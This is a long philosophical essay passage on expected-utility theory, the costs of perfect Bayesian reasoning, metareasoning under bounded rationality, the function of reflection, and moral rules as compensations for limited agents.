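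The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that ranks all options as the agent does and values each lottery at the average of its prizes. In the notation of *Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides, a lottery that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on up to oₖ, has the utility

u([p₁: o₁, …, pₖ: oₖ]) = Σ pᵢ u(oᵢ)

This function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), a formalised version of the proof, groups the axioms differently but also shows that they are necessary and sufficient.

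We can describe any agent that obeys the axioms as maximising expected utility, but the theorem does not show that such an agent contains a utility function or calculates anything. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, the 1944 hypothesis has the same mathematical form as Daniel Bernoulli's much older one but a somewhat different interpretation, and its main novelty was starting from preferences.

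### Probabilities from choices

An agent chooses under risk when it knows the chances, as in a lottery, and under uncertainty when it doesn't, as with wild berries. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with the standard theory of choice under risk, and Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage with the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Under uncertainty, a single choice can have several explanations. A forager that leaves a berry alone may think it is poisonous, or may just not be hungry. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the difficulty as untangling what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice.

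Ramsey began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth the agent does not care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent prefers a fig to a nut. One bet gives it the fig if the number is even and the nut if it is odd, and a second bet swaps the prizes. If the agent is indifferent between the two bets, it must give "even" a probability of one half. We can then use the number of stars as a fair coin to measure utilities, much as von Neumann used lotteries.

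Once we have the utilities, we can work out the agent's other probabilities. Suppose the forager is indifferent between eating the untested berry and eating a snack with a utility of 1. Then the forager's probability p that the berry is safe must satisfy 10p − 20(1 − p) = 1, so p is 0.7. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a replacement that doesn't use ethically neutral propositions.

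Savage gave a full system in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and set out postulates for preferences among acts. The best known is the sure-thing principle. Roughly, you should prefer one act to another now if you would prefer it both on learning that some event had happened and on learning that it had not. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his postulates fit a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

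Some common preferences are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example, an urn holds 100 red balls and 200 others that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". If they care only about the money, the first preference requires red to be more probable than green, and the second requires it to be less probable.

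The uniqueness of Savage's probabilities also depends on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which choices alone cannot test. If we drop it, we can describe the forager as giving the berry a probability of 0.5 of being safe, as long as we multiply all its utilities by 1.4 if the berry is safe and by 0.6 if it is poisonous. Eating then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 12 = 1, just as before. The forager also makes the same choice after tasting something bitter, and both sets of numbers fit everything it does.

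### Two ways to read the result

*Preference* shows how to turn the 1944 theorem into an argument that rational agents maximise expected utility. The argument is that a rational agent's preferences obey the axioms, so by the theorem some utility function fits them, and this function is the agent's true utility function. The last claim goes beyond the mathematics. One defence of it is that to have a utility function is simply to have preferences with this pattern. An alternative view is that utilities and probabilities are real internal states that cause an agent's choices, so choices are only evidence for them.

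In 1926 Ramsey understood subjective probabilities psychologically, but three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated them as part of a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. In favour of the psychological view, *Preference* points out that psychologists have almost entirely abandoned behaviourism, the view that we should define mental states by observable behaviour, because they found it hard to explain what even simple animals do without goals and perceptions as inner causes. A forager's confidence could be a real state of its brain even if its brain contains no numbers. We would use "0.7" to measure that state, as we use centimetres to measure length.

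If we define the perfect Bayesian agent by its choices, a woman who feels hungry, dreads poison and agonises over every berry qualifies as long as her choices follow the right pattern. *Bounded Rationality*, another chapter of the same textbook, stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility "says nothing about the internal processes that lead to these choices." We therefore cannot infer whether the agent is conscious from the fact that the theory leaves consciousness out.

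Pruss could accept this, because he claims only that the agent doesn't need consciousness, and a single unconscious mechanism that made the right choices would be enough to show that. But when he asks about evolution, he treats the four parts as machinery that could have taken the place of ours. If they only describe a pattern of choices, a conscious mind isn't an alternative to them, since it could be what makes a creature's choices fit the pattern. So his question makes sense only if we read the probabilities and utilities as real internal states. Even then, he would need a further argument to show that nobody feels those states.

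### Block's table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives an extreme example of how little behaviour reveals about what produces it. Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense, as listed by a team of programmers. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. It answers each later remark by finding a conversation that begins with everything typed and printed so far. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says.

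Block extends the example to a robot. Senses with limited resolution can receive only a finite number of inputs in a finite time, so in principle programmers could list a response to every possible history of sights and sounds. He also answers the objection that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent". Someone who plays two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other, plays brilliant chess, but we stop admiring the player when we learn the method.

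The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones (a rough guess that Block calls arbitrary), there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence. If so, the machine does not show that intelligence depends on inner processes. But the dispute does not affect the point relevant here, that something can produce suitable responses by looking them up.

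Three foragers could similarly make the same choices in different ways. The first multiplies and adds as in the berry example. The second follows a table of rules, such as nibbling an unknown berry and eating it only if it isn't bitter. The third is hungry and finds bitterness disgusting. Because their choices are the same, the representation theorems apply equally to all three. If the table covers every lottery and swap we might offer, an observer using Ramsey's method would conclude that the second forager gives the berry a 0.7 probability of being safe, although it doesn't store that number. But if probabilities must be real internal states, the second forager is not a Bayesian agent.

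### What the database would cost

Block says the point of his machine is to "substitute memory for intelligence". Pruss's agent also needs a great deal of memory. Without further assumptions, an agent that has opinions about 30 yes-or-no facts needs a probability for every combination of answers, because the probabilities of "it is warm" and "the window is open" do not determine the probability that both are true. There are 2³⁰ combinations, and since their probabilities must add up to 1, the last one follows from the rest. The agent therefore needs 1,073,741,823 numbers, compared with three in the forager's table for two facts.

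A phone could store the table for 30 facts, but every extra fact doubles its size. *Bounded Rationality* calculates that 50 facts, "an absurdly small number", would need about 2.25 quadrillion entries, including utilities. With 300 facts, the probabilities alone take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about twenty billion numbers. The agent would also have to revise the table whenever it learned something.

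Many facts have little to do with one another. Warm weather makes it more likely both that a window is open and that people are in the street, but once we know that it is warm, knowing about the window may not help us predict whether people are in the street. Under this assumption, we need five numbers instead of seven to describe the three facts. Computer scientists use Bayesian networks to exploit such patterns. If each of 300 facts except the first depended directly on just one other, the network would need only 599 numbers. The network achieves the kind of compression Pruss had in mind without consciousness, and it loses no information if the independence assumptions are true.

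A small network can still be hard to use. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for a large class of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. One such puzzle is to decide whether 300 coins can be arranged to satisfy a thousand conditions, such as "coin 4 is heads, or coin 19 is tails, or coin 207 is heads". A network of about twelve thousand numbers can represent the coins, the conditions and a chain of checks that all the conditions hold. The last check has a probability above zero exactly when some arrangement of the coins satisfies every condition, so calculating that probability solves the puzzle. Cooper's result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. *Bounded Rationality* adds that efficient approximations exist and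 that there is evidence the brain uses some of them.

The chapter also suggests that people might satisfy the theory's constraints on preferences without calculating expected utilities. In easy cases they surely can. But suppose we offer an agent a free bet that pays if a random toss of the 300 coins satisfies all the conditions. A perfect Bayesian agent will prefer the bet to nothing if the puzzle has a solution, and be indifferent if it has none. We could read the answer off its choice, so something in the agent must have solved the puzzle or stored the solution, though defining the agent by its choices doesn't specify how.

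The same difficulty arises in logic and arithmetic, because a perfect Bayesian agent is already certain of whatever follows from its evidence, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most of us know, but few of us would find it in time. A perfect Bayesian agent always would, even for a number with a thousand digits. No computer can be logically omniscient if its beliefs are expressed in a rich enough language, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide which sentences of standard logic are logical truths. AIXI, a much later ideal agent, cannot be computed either.

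### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that people could not apply his theory to everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would have a person choose a plan for the rest of her life, with a response to every possible turn of events. Savage thought this ridiculous because nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He therefore applied the theory to "small worlds", limited situations in which a person considers only a few possibilities and ignores the rest.

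The berry example is a small world that includes two facts about the berry but not whether a leopard is behind the bush. The forager may calculate correctly and still get eaten. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always need judgement and experience. Pruss's agent avoids the problem by having one database for everything. A creature that cannot maintain such a database needs some way to select what to leave out, and none of the four parts provides one. Reflection might help, but so would an inherited habit of attending to rustling bushes.

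### Simple to describe, expensive to run

Pruss calls the perfect Bayesian agent "really quite simple". To explain this in the comments, he imagines a Bayesian system that does science and builds spaceships better than we do, and says its algorithm is very simple but needs a great deal of memory and speed. A program for perfect chess is simple in the same way. A few lines of code can tell a computer to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game and work backwards, but no computer could finish running the program.

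The short description leaves out the contents of the database. The human genome could not list a person's starting probabilities one by one, even for 30 facts. That table takes about 34 billion bits at 32 bits a number, and the genome's roughly three billion letters hold about six billion bits. Evolution would need a compact rule that generated good starting probabilities, and the description of the agent could be no shorter than that rule.

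Natural selection works on animals that must grow from a fertilised egg, live on the food they find and react before something eats them. For them, the resources a mechanism needs to run matter far more than the length of its description. So it is not surprising that our ancestors did not evolve into perfect Bayesian agents. But Pruss's puzzle is mainly about consciousness, and he has a further argument about that. He thinks the spaceship-building system would not be conscious, because it is just a spam filter with more memory, speed, inputs and outputs. He asks why it would become conscious if we made it less intelligent by replacing its optimal calculations with heuristics and ways of checking them, so that it needed less memory and speed.

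Angra Mainyu, the commenter who had pressed Pruss on evolution, questioned whether this would be dumbing down, since the complex heuristics might be what makes the difference. Block's machine, which has an enormous memory but no intelligence, supports the point. Block thinks it lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps involving general principles for learning and solving problems. A creature with little memory needs such principles more than one that can look everything up, so a system that is changed to use fewer resources may also acquire a new kind of organisation. Pruss's argument gives no reason to think that this organisation is irrelevant to consciousness. But Block was writing about intelligence, and someone could agree with him and still doubt that better organised processing would feel like anything.

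## 1955 to today: reflection as the management of limited thinking

Savage gave no rule for what people who cannot plan for everything should leave out. One explanation of why minds reflect starts from this gap. Thinking takes time and energy, so a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory or computing power, does better if it has some process for choosing what to think about and when to stop. Pruss allowed that some reflection might make up for our limits, and work going back to the 1950s explains how it could.

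### Simon and Good

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that real organisms can manage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon thought economists were wrong to stop studying how people reason and look only at what they choose. Reasoning about a decision takes time and effort, which a theory of choices alone cannot account for.

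Simon suggested satisficing, which means going through the options until one is good enough. A forager that needs forty berries walks until it finds a bush with forty and stops, without checking whether the next bush has sixty. The forager doesn't need probabilities, but it needs a sensible standard, since a forager that insists on a thousand berries will walk all day. Reinhard Selten later described agents that raise or lower their standards depending on what proves feasible.

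In *Rational Decisions*, a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, the statistician I. J. Good kept expected utility as the standard but pointed out that following its rules takes time and effort. He later called ordinary expected-utility maximisation "Type I" rationality, and maximisation that also takes account of the time and effort of thinking "Type II". By the Type II standard, deciding by a rough guess can be right when a better answer would take more effort than it is worth.

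### What a thought is worth

To apply Good's idea, an agent must estimate what a piece of thinking is worth before doing it. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to do this in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action the agent can choose, with an expected benefit to weigh against the time it takes.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and the agent's estimate for option B is 9. More thought would show that B is really worth 5 or 13, with equal chance. If the agent acts now, it takes A and gets 10. If it thinks first, half the time it will discover that B is worth 13 and switch, and the other half it will stay with A and get 10. Its expected result is 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5. Thinking therefore pays if it costs less than 1.5. In general,

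value of a computation = E[best estimate afterwards] − best estimate now − cost

where E stands for the average over the possible results of the computation.

The benefit comes entirely from the chance that thinking will change the agent's choice. If thinking could only move the estimate of B to 8 or 10, B would never beat A, and the agent would gain nothing. Checking whether A is really worth 9.5 or 10.5 would also gain nothing, because A beats B either way. So the agent can also use the rule to decide what to think about, which in this case is B, the uncertain runner-up. Close decisions deserve more thought as well. Had B started at 9.9, with 5.9 and 13.9 as the possible results, thinking about it would have been worth 1.95.

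Russell and Wefald suggested estimating the value of a computation as if the agent had to act straight afterwards. This shortcut is quick but can go wrong. Suppose A is estimated at 10 and B at 9, and two separate calculations would each move B's estimate up or down by 0.8. After one of them, B stands at 9.8 or 8.2, still below A, so under the shortcut the first calculation is worth nothing and the agent stops. But if both calculations raise the estimate, B reaches 10.6. That happens a quarter of the time and gives an average gain of 0.15. An agent that did the second calculation only when the first had raised B's estimate would do one and a half calculations on average, so the plan would be worthwhile whenever each calculation reduced utility by less than 0.1.

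The formula resembles the reasoning that led the forager to taste a berry before eating it. But tasting provides new evidence, while thinking only works out what the agent's existing evidence already implies, and a perfect Bayesian agent has nothing left to work out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with an exercise in which an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which turn is better and then take it. If calculating reduces utility at all, the third option is never the best, because a perfect agent already has the answer.

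Savage saw that this makes the theory awkward as advice to people. In 1967 he imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but was inclined to think that this would "entail paradox".

### Deciding how long to decide

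The paradox he feared arises because deciding how much to think also takes thought. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, describe this as a problem of dividing limited resources. Thinking about how to tackle a problem can greatly reduce the work of solving it, but it uses resources that would otherwise go towards the solution. A reasoner therefore has to find the right division between the two, and finding it also takes resources.

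*Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), by the economist John Conlisk, gives a simple model in which a person can use a rule of thumb without effort, or spend effort to get closer to the perfect choice. Suppose the rule of thumb loses 16 compared with the perfect choice, and each unit of effort halves that loss but reduces the payoff by 1.5.

| Units of effort | Loss from an imperfect choice | Cost of effort | Total |
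|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The person should stop after three units and accept a loss of 2. If the penalty for effort were more than 8 a unit, the rule of thumb would be best. If there were no penalty, they would go on thinking forever and arrive at the perfect choice. Pruss's agent is this special case of the model.

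However, the person needs the whole table to find out that three units are best, and drawing it up takes effort that the table does not include. Conlisk calls the original problem P and the problem with the effort of thinking added F(P). Adding the effort of solving F(P) gives a third problem, F²(P), and so on without end. Someone who cannot solve P has no obvious way to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. The economist Miles Kimball argues in *Cognitive Economics* that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than the decision itself.

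Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress is less damaging than it looks. In his example, a person chooses between an act that pays $100 and one that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person knows everything that determines which act is better, but doesn't know which one is. Lipman treats the person as uncertain whether the number is prime, even though one of the two possibilities is logically impossible.

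The person can also try to reduce this uncertainty, for example by using a computer or buying a book of algorithms, so we add these actions to the list of options. The person may be unsure how well the new options work, so we add ways of finding that out, and continue. Lipman proves that there is always a set of options to which another round adds nothing, though reaching it can take more rounds than an ordinary infinite sequence contains. Such a set already includes every way the person has of improving their view of it, so they only have to take the option that looks best to them. Lipman thinks we must assume that people do this, however mistaken their view may be.

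Lipman's result shows that one can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide, but it does not show how anyone makes that choice. Lipman says explicitly that the theorist, not the agent, goes through the infinite sequence. Conlisk doubts that the end of such a sequence has to correspond to any problem a real decision-maker faces. He concludes that some process other than optimising, such as learning or adaptation, has to end the regress, and quotes the economist Leif Johansen: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

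Learned and inherited rules let a creature act without first working out how long to think. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A fielder can catch a ball without computing its path, by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range. The fielder therefore doesn't have to decide how long to spend on the calculation. A rule about thinking, such as "think longer when two options are close and a lot depends on the choice", can work in the same way. Once natural selection or practice has produced a rule, the creature can use it thousands of times without having to find it again. Some moral rules may also save thought in this way.

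Learning will not always find the best rule. Conlisk points out that a person needs a long series of problems that call for the same amount of thought, and even then must happen to find that amount. But the effort of controlling one's thinking need not cancel the benefit. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) developed a method for a computer to learn which computations to perform. It came close to the best possible performance on all three tasks they tested: deciding when to stop, dividing effort between options, and planning. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, even after they counted the overhead of choosing what to compute.

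If the regress has to end in a rule that nothing checks, a mind cannot supervise all of its own thinking. It may supervise some of it, and perhaps some of that supervision, but the top level works well or badly without any check.

### How people spend their thinking

Several of the same researchers ran four experiments, published in 2022, to test how closely people match the theory. Nobody can watch a person plan, so the researchers had participants plan through mouse clicks.

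In the first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web, three steps at a time. Each circle in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, a player could click a circle to see its value, starting next to the spider and working outwards, but each click brought a three-second delay. The clicks stood for steps of thought, and the delay for the time those steps take. The researchers could then compute the strategy that earned the most points after subtracting a penalty for each click's delay, and compare it with what people did.

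On average, the players earned 0.92 points a round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they used, and 4.94 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random. When they looked further, 81.5 per cent of their clicks were on the most promising route at that point, or one tied for it, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. They also tended to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, as the optimal strategy does, but they responded to the size of the lead much less than they should have. The optimal model best predicted the clicks of 45 players, and a simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route best predicted those of 41.

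A fixed habit could produce such results if it happened to suit the game. The second experiment, with 298 people, therefore varied where the large gains and losses lay, and people changed their strategy to match. When the large gains and losses were at the start of each path, the best strategy was to look at the first step of every path. When they were at the end, it was best to follow one path all the way down before trying another.

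In the third experiment, players could click anywhere, and they tended to look at the end of the routes first when the largest values were there. But they also preferred to work forwards, which the theory did not predict. When distance made no difference to the size of the values, 92.4 per cent of their clicks followed on from a circle they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy. This did little harm to their results. In the fourth experiment, people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, and the optimal model predicted their searches best only after the researchers had added this preference for working forwards.

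These results support the theory well, but the test conditions were easy. The players had plenty of practice with immediate feedback, and everything they uncovered stayed visible on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that people may plan less well when they have to keep the steps in their heads, and that clicking may itself change how people plan.

The experiments also bear on the regress. Choosing what to click in the first game is a problem with over four billion possible states, so the players cannot have solved it in their heads. The researchers do not know how people get so close to the solution. One possible explanation was that people take a shortcut, valuing each step as if they had to act straight afterwards, but this predicted their behaviour poorly. Another is that people learn rapidly, though the researchers say nobody yet understands how they could learn so fast.

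The results explain less about why minds reflect than they may seem to. They show that people control their planning well, but a player can stop clicking at the right moment without thinking about their own thinking. This control needs some record of how good each option looks and how uncertain that is, which is closer to what Block called monitoring than to self-consciousness. The theory also gives no reason to question one's aims, since it takes the points as given.

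### Sharing confidence

A different answer is that we keep track of our own thinking so that we can tell others about it. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues tested what pairs of people gain by doing so. Each member of a pair saw two brief displays of striped patches. One display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person said privately which display they thought it was in. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

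The paper compares several accounts of what the members pass on. In the most successful one, each passes on a confidence, which is the strength of what they saw divided by the amount of noise in their vision. The pair adds the two confidences, counting those for the first display as positive and those for the second as negative, and goes with the sign of the total. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to small differences in contrast, the sensitivity of the pair is

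s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The formula adds the two sensitivities because the signals add up, and divides by √2 because the noise also adds up, but more slowly, since the two people's errors partly cancel. Two observers who each have a sensitivity of 1 score 1.41 as a pair, so they do better together than either does alone. If one scores 1 and the other 0.3, the pair scores only 0.92, and the better observer would have done better to ignore the partner. The break-even point is where the weaker observer's sensitivity is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the stronger's.

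The results fitted this well. Evenly matched pairs did better than their better member alone, but when the experimenters made one person's display noisier, so that the two were badly matched, the pair could do worse than that member. Pairs who talked gained even when nobody told them whether their answers were right, while pairs who got this feedback but could not talk gained nothing.

Confidence combines what a person saw and how noisy their vision was into one message. If the members could share the two separately, the best pair sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better observer's. The partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 would then reach 1.04. People apparently do not manage this in conversation, so their confidence can mislead a partner when their abilities differ.

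A perfect Bayesian agent would need no extra feature to share its confidence with others, because it could simply output its probabilities. People need some way to judge their own uncertainty, and those who judged it accurately plausibly benefited from talking about it. But that cannot fully explain the ability's origin if other animals have it. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported that two rhesus monkeys, given the choice of taking a memory test or declining it for a smaller but certain reward, did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. Since the monkeys had nobody to report their confidence to, sharing probably built on monitoring that already helped individuals make decisions.

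### Reasons for other people

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning, by which they mean finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. They hold that most of our inferences are quick and intuitive and involve no attention to reasons.

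Mercier and Sperber's main evidence is that people reason one-sidedly. In experiments, people mostly look for reasons in favour of what they think. If the function of reasoning were to correct our own beliefs, we would expect them to look for reasons against their views. This bias is a defect in a lone thinker but useful in an advocate. Mercier and Sperber add that people are much better at judging other people's arguments than at criticising their own, at least when they care about the answer.

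One of their examples is a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose only E, or E and 4. In a study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one in ten students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with about three in four groups that discussed it.

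People do not give up a wrong answer to this puzzle just because someone sounds sure, so deference to a member who found the answer does not explain why groups do better. Each person has to see why the 7 matters, and an argument can show them. The theory is less convincing as an account of everything reasoning does, because people also work out routes and repairs with nobody to convince, sometimes very well. Mercier and Sperber can reply that reasoning may have uses besides its main one, but this makes their claim about its main function harder to test.

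Still, their account covers one-sided thinking, which limited computing power does not explain. A creature short of time should think briefly, but it has no obvious reason to consider only one side. Two perfect Bayesian agents, by comparison, could settle many disagreements by exchanging their evidence. If one wanted to mislead the other, it might still choose what to reveal, but it would not need to convince itself first.

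### Kornblith's objection

All these accounts suppose that reflection does some good. In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers have greatly overrated it. He rejects the view, held by many of them, that knowledge, reasoning, freedom or being subject to norms requires us to step back from our beliefs and desires and assess them.

One of his arguments is a regress like the one in Lipman and Conlisk. Suppose we cannot trust a belief until we have reflected on it. Reflection produces a second belief, that the first is well founded, but the second comes from the same fallible mind and so needs checking too. If the second belief can be in order without a check, then in principle the first could be as well. What matters is whether the process that produced a belief is reliable, and reflection is just another process that can be more or less reliable.

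He also draws on psychology to argue that this degree is often low. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right while 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Someone who reflects in this way before trusting a judgement will usually endorse it and feel surer of it, without being more likely to be right.

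The evidence counts against reflection as a search for the causes of one's own judgements more than it counts against the kinds of monitoring discussed above. Bahrami's pairs could gain from talking only because their confidence carried information about whether they were right, and a person can have a fair idea of how sure to be without knowing why. Reflection could also be useful sometimes even if, as Kornblith claims, it is unnecessary. Kornblith, Mercier and Sperber all hold that a person reasoning alone tends to confirm what they already think, but they differ over what follows. Mercier and Sperber think the remedy is to reason with someone who disagrees.

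People do catch mistakes by reflecting on their own work. Adding up a column of figures again can expose an error because the second addition is partly independent of the first. When people go back over their reasons for a cherished opinion, the second look is much less independent of the first.

### Whether the reflection has to be felt

The value-of-computation formula has no term for experience. It needs estimates, a measure of their uncertainty, and a penalty for further computation, and computers already use all of these to decide when to stop. People can share their confidence and argue with their reasons only if both are available for speech. That makes them access conscious in Block's sense, but it does not follow that there must be something it is like to be confident.

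Mental effort is the best candidate for a useful feeling here. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the unpleasant sense of effort during a hard task reflects what the mind could gain by working on something else, and pushes us to switch when that gain becomes large. If so, the feeling corresponds closely to the cost term in the formula. This could explain why effort feels worse when there is something better to do. It also fits James's remark that consciousness fades as an activity becomes habitual, because habits take little thought and seldom keep the mind from other work.

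Harnad's question applies to this proposal as it did to pain, and an identity theorist can again answer that in us the feeling is the signal. But this answer relies on a theory of what feelings are, and it would work equally well if thinking took no time or effort and the signal had some other job. The time and effort that thinking takes explain why a creature needs to keep track of its own thinking, but they give it no separate reason to feel anything while doing so. Pruss's doubt about consciousness therefore still stands, although his guess looks right for the simpler kinds of reflection.

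## 1981 to today: moral constraints in limited and in perfect agents

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that the word "ought" is out of place for a holy will, such as God's, because a holy will already wants whatever the moral law requires. Humans have desires that can conflict with the law, so they experience it as a constraint.

Pruss's agent need not be holy, since its utility function could favour anything. But Kant's remark suggests that our moral constraints may make up for something we lack, and several philosophers and psychologists have tried to identify what that is. Others have argued that even an agent that calculated perfectly would do better with moral constraints if the agents around it could recognise its character.

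### The archangel and the prole

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare held that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he imagined two extreme characters. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks with superhuman speed and has no bias towards itself. It works out the consequences of every option and picks the best, so it does not need general rules such as "keep your promises". The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think this way at all and relies on rules and habits learned from others.

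Hare thought that each of us resembles both characters at different times. We have too little time and information to weigh every act, and we easily talk ourselves into exceptions that suit us. He therefore recommended that we think like archangels when we have time, mainly to choose rules for everyday use. The best rules are those that, if generally accepted, would bring our acts closest to the ones an archangel would choose.

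Hare wanted these rules to be firmer than rules of thumb. A cook can ignore a rule of thumb about boiling eggs without regret, but a decently brought-up person is reluctant to break a promise and feels bad afterwards, even if breaking it was right. This reluctance is useful because a rule that people abandon for any clever argument offers little protection against haste and special pleading.

Bernard Williams objected that nobody can combine the two ways of thinking. If I see my horror of lying as just a useful device, it may stop influencing me, and as long as it does influence me, I cannot see it that way. This difficulty is real but perhaps not fatal, since most of us can fear heights and also consider that fear useful.

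### Rules against self-serving error

Bias is another reason for rules, besides lack of time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that people run on "corrupted hardware". Some of our ancestors sincerely believed that they would rule for the good of the tribe, used power to benefit themselves once they had it, and left more descendants as a result. Seizing power can therefore seem altruistic to the person planning it, but this is poor evidence that the plan would help anyone else. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who cares about the tribe should refuse to seize power by cheating, even when the tribe would gain from it, a rule that sounds like nonsense in classical decision theory.

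Some made-up numbers show how the rule can make sense. Suppose that seizing power would really help the tribe in 5 cases out of 100. An ambitious person recognises all 5, but also mistakes 30 per cent of the other 95, or 28.5 cases, for helpful ones. Of the 33.5 cases that look helpful to this person, only about 15 per cent really are. If a harmful seizure does as much harm as a helpful one does good, the tribe is much better off with a flat ban.

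A perfect Bayesian agent with the same misleading impressions would not need the ban. It would treat "this looks helpful" as evidence, much as the forager treated the bitter taste, and conclude that the plan had a 15 per cent chance of helping. People cannot reliably make this correction, because the bias that distorts their view of the plan can also distort their estimate of how biased they are.

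The rule depends on which way an agent's estimates err. Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite fault, which overestimate the harm their self-serving acts do to others. They would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He follows the usual human prohibitions himself, but does not think they would suit a society of artificial minds that made accurate estimates.

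One commenter, Jef Allbright, thought the post neglected another reason for rules, that nobody can foresee all the indirect consequences of an act. This is a good reason for limited agents like us, but it would not apply to a perfect Bayesian agent, which can average over all the possibilities without knowing which will happen. Phil Goetz asked a harder question, whether corruption comes only from the peculiar history of our species or whether competition would make it benefit other agents too. If corruption would benefit any agent that has rivals, accurate estimates would not remove it.

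### Rules as ready-made agreements

Hare and Yudkowsky treat moral rules as substitutes for working out what would do the most good overall. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that many rules are instead substitutes for negotiation. They start from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit each of them. Ideally, everyone concerned would bargain over each case, but this takes too much time and effort.

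The two ideals can lead to different outcomes. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would be unlikely to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. Each person then gets five tokens, and the total is $15.

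Levine and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. One is to imagine the bargaining, or remember what people agreed to in similar cases, instead of actually bargaining. The other is to settle on something that covers more than a single case, such as how much weight to give each person's welfare, or a rule about what to do. A useful rule must be neither too specific nor too general. A ban on stealing from a particular woman in a particular café on 7 May would almost never apply, and "Don't do anything!" would forbid too much.

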